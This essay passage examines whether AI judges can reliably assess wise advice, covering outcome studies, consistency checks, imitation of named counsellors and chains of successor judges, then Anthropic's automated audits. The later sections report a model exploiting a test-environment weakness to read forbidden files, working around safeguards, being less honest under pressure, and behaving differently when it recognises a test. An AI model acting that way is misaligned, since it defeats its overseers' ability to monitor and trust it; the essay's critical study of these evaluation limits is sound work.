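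Leong also worries about combining the views of many raters. Warren Buffett might give wise advice about getting rich and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but a mixture of their advice could be unwise. In Joyce's case, some raters might want her to commit to the business and others might want her to commit to her grandchildren. A judge trained on the average of their views could favour a compromise that none of them would recommend, such as running the shop three days a week and spending the other four with her son.

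### Can later outcomes break the circle?

The most direct reply to the circularity argument is to find out what happened to the people who took the advice. Outcomes don't come from a model, so they could make premise 4 false. One outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was sound, but luck should even out over thousands of people.

A developer would need to follow many people to compare two models by the outcomes of their advice. Suppose 60% of the people who get advice from one model are glad of their decision two years later, compared with 57% for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the developer would have to randomly assign about 4,200 people to each model and follow up with all of them. By the time the results arrived, it would probably have replaced both models several times. Being glad of a decision also isn't the same as having decided wisely, so someone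 would still have to judge the outcomes.

Short-term predictions are more practical. Alston discusses the argument that perception must be reliable because it lets people predict events successfully. He points out that this is circular, since people have to use perception to see whether the predictions came true. A model judge avoids this problem because people can check its predictions without it. Before anyone follows the advice, the judge could predict how many people will act on each reply within a month, or how many will speak to the relative concerned. A judge that rates the questioning reply higher because it predicts that Joyce will ring her son would lose credibility if almost nobody who got such replies made the call. Bad predictions would show that the judge doesn't understand how people respond to advice, though accurate ones wouldn't make it wise.

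### Can consistency checks?

A developer can run consistency checks without waiting for outcomes or paying raters. The developer might replace Joyce with a grandfather, reword her message, or describe the situation from her son's side, and see whether the judge applies the same standards.

These checks catch random errors but not consistent ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alvin Goldman's suggestion that people would notice if sight were randomly unreliable, because their beliefs would constantly conflict. If sight were wrong in the same way every time, their beliefs would fit together and nobody would notice. Similarly, a judge that always overrates balanced wording will do so for grandmothers, grandfathers and sons alike, and will pass every check.

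Agreement between judges has the same limit. Alston also considers the argument that perception must be reliable because independent observers usually report the same thing, but model judges with correlated errors aren't independent.

### Can human anchor ratings?

Anchor ratings do break the chain of models judging other models, since people supply them. But they also introduce the raters' mistakes, which Leong gives several reasons to expect.

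He prefers to train models to imitate particular people whom the developer considers wise. Claims about what a person would say are easier to check than claims about what is wise, because the developer can ask the person, or withhold some of their writing and test whether the model predicts it. A developer applying this to judging would train a judge to score replies as one experienced counsellor would, then have the counsellor score 100 new replies to check its scores.

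A good match would show that the judge had copied the counsellor faithfully, but not that the counsellor was wise. Somebody still has to choose whom to imitate. Leong thinks the visibility of this choice is an advantage, because ordinary ratings involve the same subjectivity less obviously. A user who disagrees with a named counsellor can at least discount that judge's verdicts, which is harder to do with the average of 40 anonymous raters.

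### Could each judge improve on the last?

Another reply is that a mediocre first judge only has to be good enough to choose a slightly better successor. Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, suggests that wisdom may help people and AI systems acquire more of it. A wiser judge is better at telling wise advice from unwise and at noticing which assumptions to question, so it could choose a better successor, which would choose a better one still.

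A judge only slightly better than a coin toss can almost always choose the wiser successor if it compares the candidates on enough dilemmas and its judgments are independent. Suppose B compares two candidates, one slightly wiser than the other, on 1,000 different dilemmas. If B picks the wiser candidate's reply 55% of the time, independently on each dilemma, that candidate will win overall about 999 times in 1,000.

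But if B has a bias that makes it pick the wiser reply only 45% of the time, the less wise candidate will win just as reliably. Adding more dilemmas makes either result more certain. Whether the chain improves or declines depends on whether the judge picks the wiser reply more than half the time, which can't be determined from its own verdicts.

Leong expects that the process can't start below some minimum level of wisdom ("garbage in, garbage out"). He thinks this level might not be high, and that it may matter more that the system isn't too ideological to break out of its existing views. He also considers the objection that intelligence is easier to train than wisdom because developers can use problems with known solutions. He answers that training for wisdom takes more care but isn't impossible.

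B's accuracy has to be above 50% in every generation. Early candidates may differ in obvious ways, such as one ignoring the son altogether, and B may be right about those 80% of the time. Later candidates might differ mainly in whether their caveats help Joyce decide, and B could be wrong about that more often than not. People would have to rate a sample of the pairs in every generation to check B's accuracy. With 400 pairs, each with a clear human preference, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so they could distinguish 55% from 45% but not 51% from 49%.

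### How Anthropic uses models to assess new models

Anthropic already relies on models to assess the character of its new models, and publishes the results in system cards, which describe its pre-release tests. The main method is an automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the procedure, describes about 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the users, supplies the results of any tools, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the new model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions covering safety, honesty and character.

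The judges often come from the same family as the model they assess. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that this was largely true of that model's evaluators, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the verdicts are stated with more confidence than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has sections on character traits, possible blind spots in the audit and self-recognition bias. It also includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. That review might catch errors, but it can't count as independent evidence for the assessment.

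The audit can produce unwelcome results. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, though better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A judge that approved every successor would not have produced these findings, so the audit is more informative than Roxanne's test of her gauge. But it doesn't measure the faults the judge can't detect.

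*Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the effect was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between. This is good evidence that the label hardly affects the stronger judges, but a judge could ignore the label completely and still miss four-fifths of the faults it shares with the new model.

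Other evidence comes from outside the audit. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, but an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found it working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the responses monitored. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. All of this evidence came from specific events, but unwise advice rarely causes an incident anyone would report, so a developer assessing advice would have to look for such evidence deliberately.

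Anthropic mostly compares a new model's results with those of earlier Claude models. Comparing it with several predecessors is safer than comparing it only with the last, but small changes can still accumulate. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6, but was slightly more likely to be overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A slight increase may not matter in one release, but similar increases over eight releases could make a model noticeably worse at giving advice. Human ratings of each release's responses to the same scenarios would show whether this was happening.

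Even a perfect judge can assess only the behaviour it sees, and new models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1. For each audit transcript, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states looked for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. A judge model then scored the evidence and found a clear connection between the two in 43% of the transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

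cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The same gap would weaken a certificate of wisdom. A candidate that recognised Joyce's dilemma as a test might ask careful questions about her son, then give the next real grandmother a quick list of steps.
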